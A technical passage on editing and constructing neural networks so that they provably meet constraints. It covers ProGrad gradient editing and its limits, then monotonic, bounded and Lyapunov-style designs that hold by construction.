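Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, change a trained network's weights as little as possible so that its gradient meets exact limits at a list of chosen inputs. Their method, ProGrad, requires hidden units in the edited layers that are active at each of these inputs to stay active there, and inactive ones to stay inactive. If ProGrad edits only one layer, the gradient is then a linear function of that layer's weights, and linear programming can find the smallest change that meets the limits.

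Suppose the small network's derivative with respect to x₁ must not exceed 0.8 at (0.3, 0.8). Only the first hidden unit is active there, so the derivative is that unit's weight for x₁, which is 1. Reducing the weight to 0.8 meets the limit there. But at (0.8, 0.3) both units are active, and the derivative is now 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, which is still too high.

ProGrad's guarantee also holds only at the listed inputs. In one experiment, Tao and Thakur trained a network with one input to imitate −x·cos(x) + sin(x). This function's derivative, x·sin(x), always lies between −x and x. After ordinary training, the network's derivative broke these limits at 4.3% of the points. ProGrad reduced this to zero in ten seconds, and the mean squared error of the output fell from 0.0017 to 0.000015. The network's derivative could still break the limits between the training points, particularly where the original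 function's derivative touches a limit, as at x = π/2. Proving that it doesn't would require bounds on the network's derivative over the whole interval.

Tao and Thakur also used ProGrad successfully on much larger networks to control explanations of individual predictions. They edited ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier, so that maps of the regions influencing its answers matched reference maps for 1,000 images. These maps use derivatives with respect to a hidden layer instead of the input. After the edit, all the limits on the maps held, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.4%. For a smaller, 50-layer version, it fell from 76.1% to 74.3%. For 200 sentences, they also limited averages of input gradients in two small language models. One model lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy, and the other gained about 2.

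### Constraints that hold by construction

For some constraints, the network's structure can rule out violations. Replacing the output f(x) with the smaller of f(x) and c ensures that it never exceeds c. This requires no search or verifier, and the guarantee still holds after retraining. But it doesn't improve the underlying prediction. If the correct output is 0.2 and the network computes 5, setting c = 1 changes the output to 1, which is still wrong.

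A ReLU network is monotonic in every input if all its weights are zero or positive, although its added constants may be negative. By the chain rule, each derivative is a sum of products of weights and ReLU derivatives, none of which can be negative. But this rule excludes many monotonic functions. Take a score that rises with income up to 1 and then stays level:

min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

This function never falls, but the formula needs two negative weights. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights can't produce it, because the slope of such a network can never decrease as an input rises. Adding units that compute min(z, 0), which level off as z rises, solves this particular problem.

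Another construction uses a limit on the slope. If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, and changing a single input by t counts as a distance of t, then g(x) + K·xᵢ is monotonic in input i, because g(x) can't fall faster than K·xᵢ rises. The drawback is that the output's slope in that input can never exceed 2K, which limits how strongly the output can respond.

Francobaldi and colleagues note that many such designs work for only one property or one type of network. Constraints that depend on the outside world are harder still to build in. Whether a Lyapunov function falls at each step, for example, depends on how the controlled system moves, so a rule about the signs of the function's weights can't guarantee it. But its shape can ensure that it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. With φ as any neural network, one such function is

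V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + 0.1·‖x − x*‖.

The verifier then has to check only that V falls as required and that the system stays within the box.
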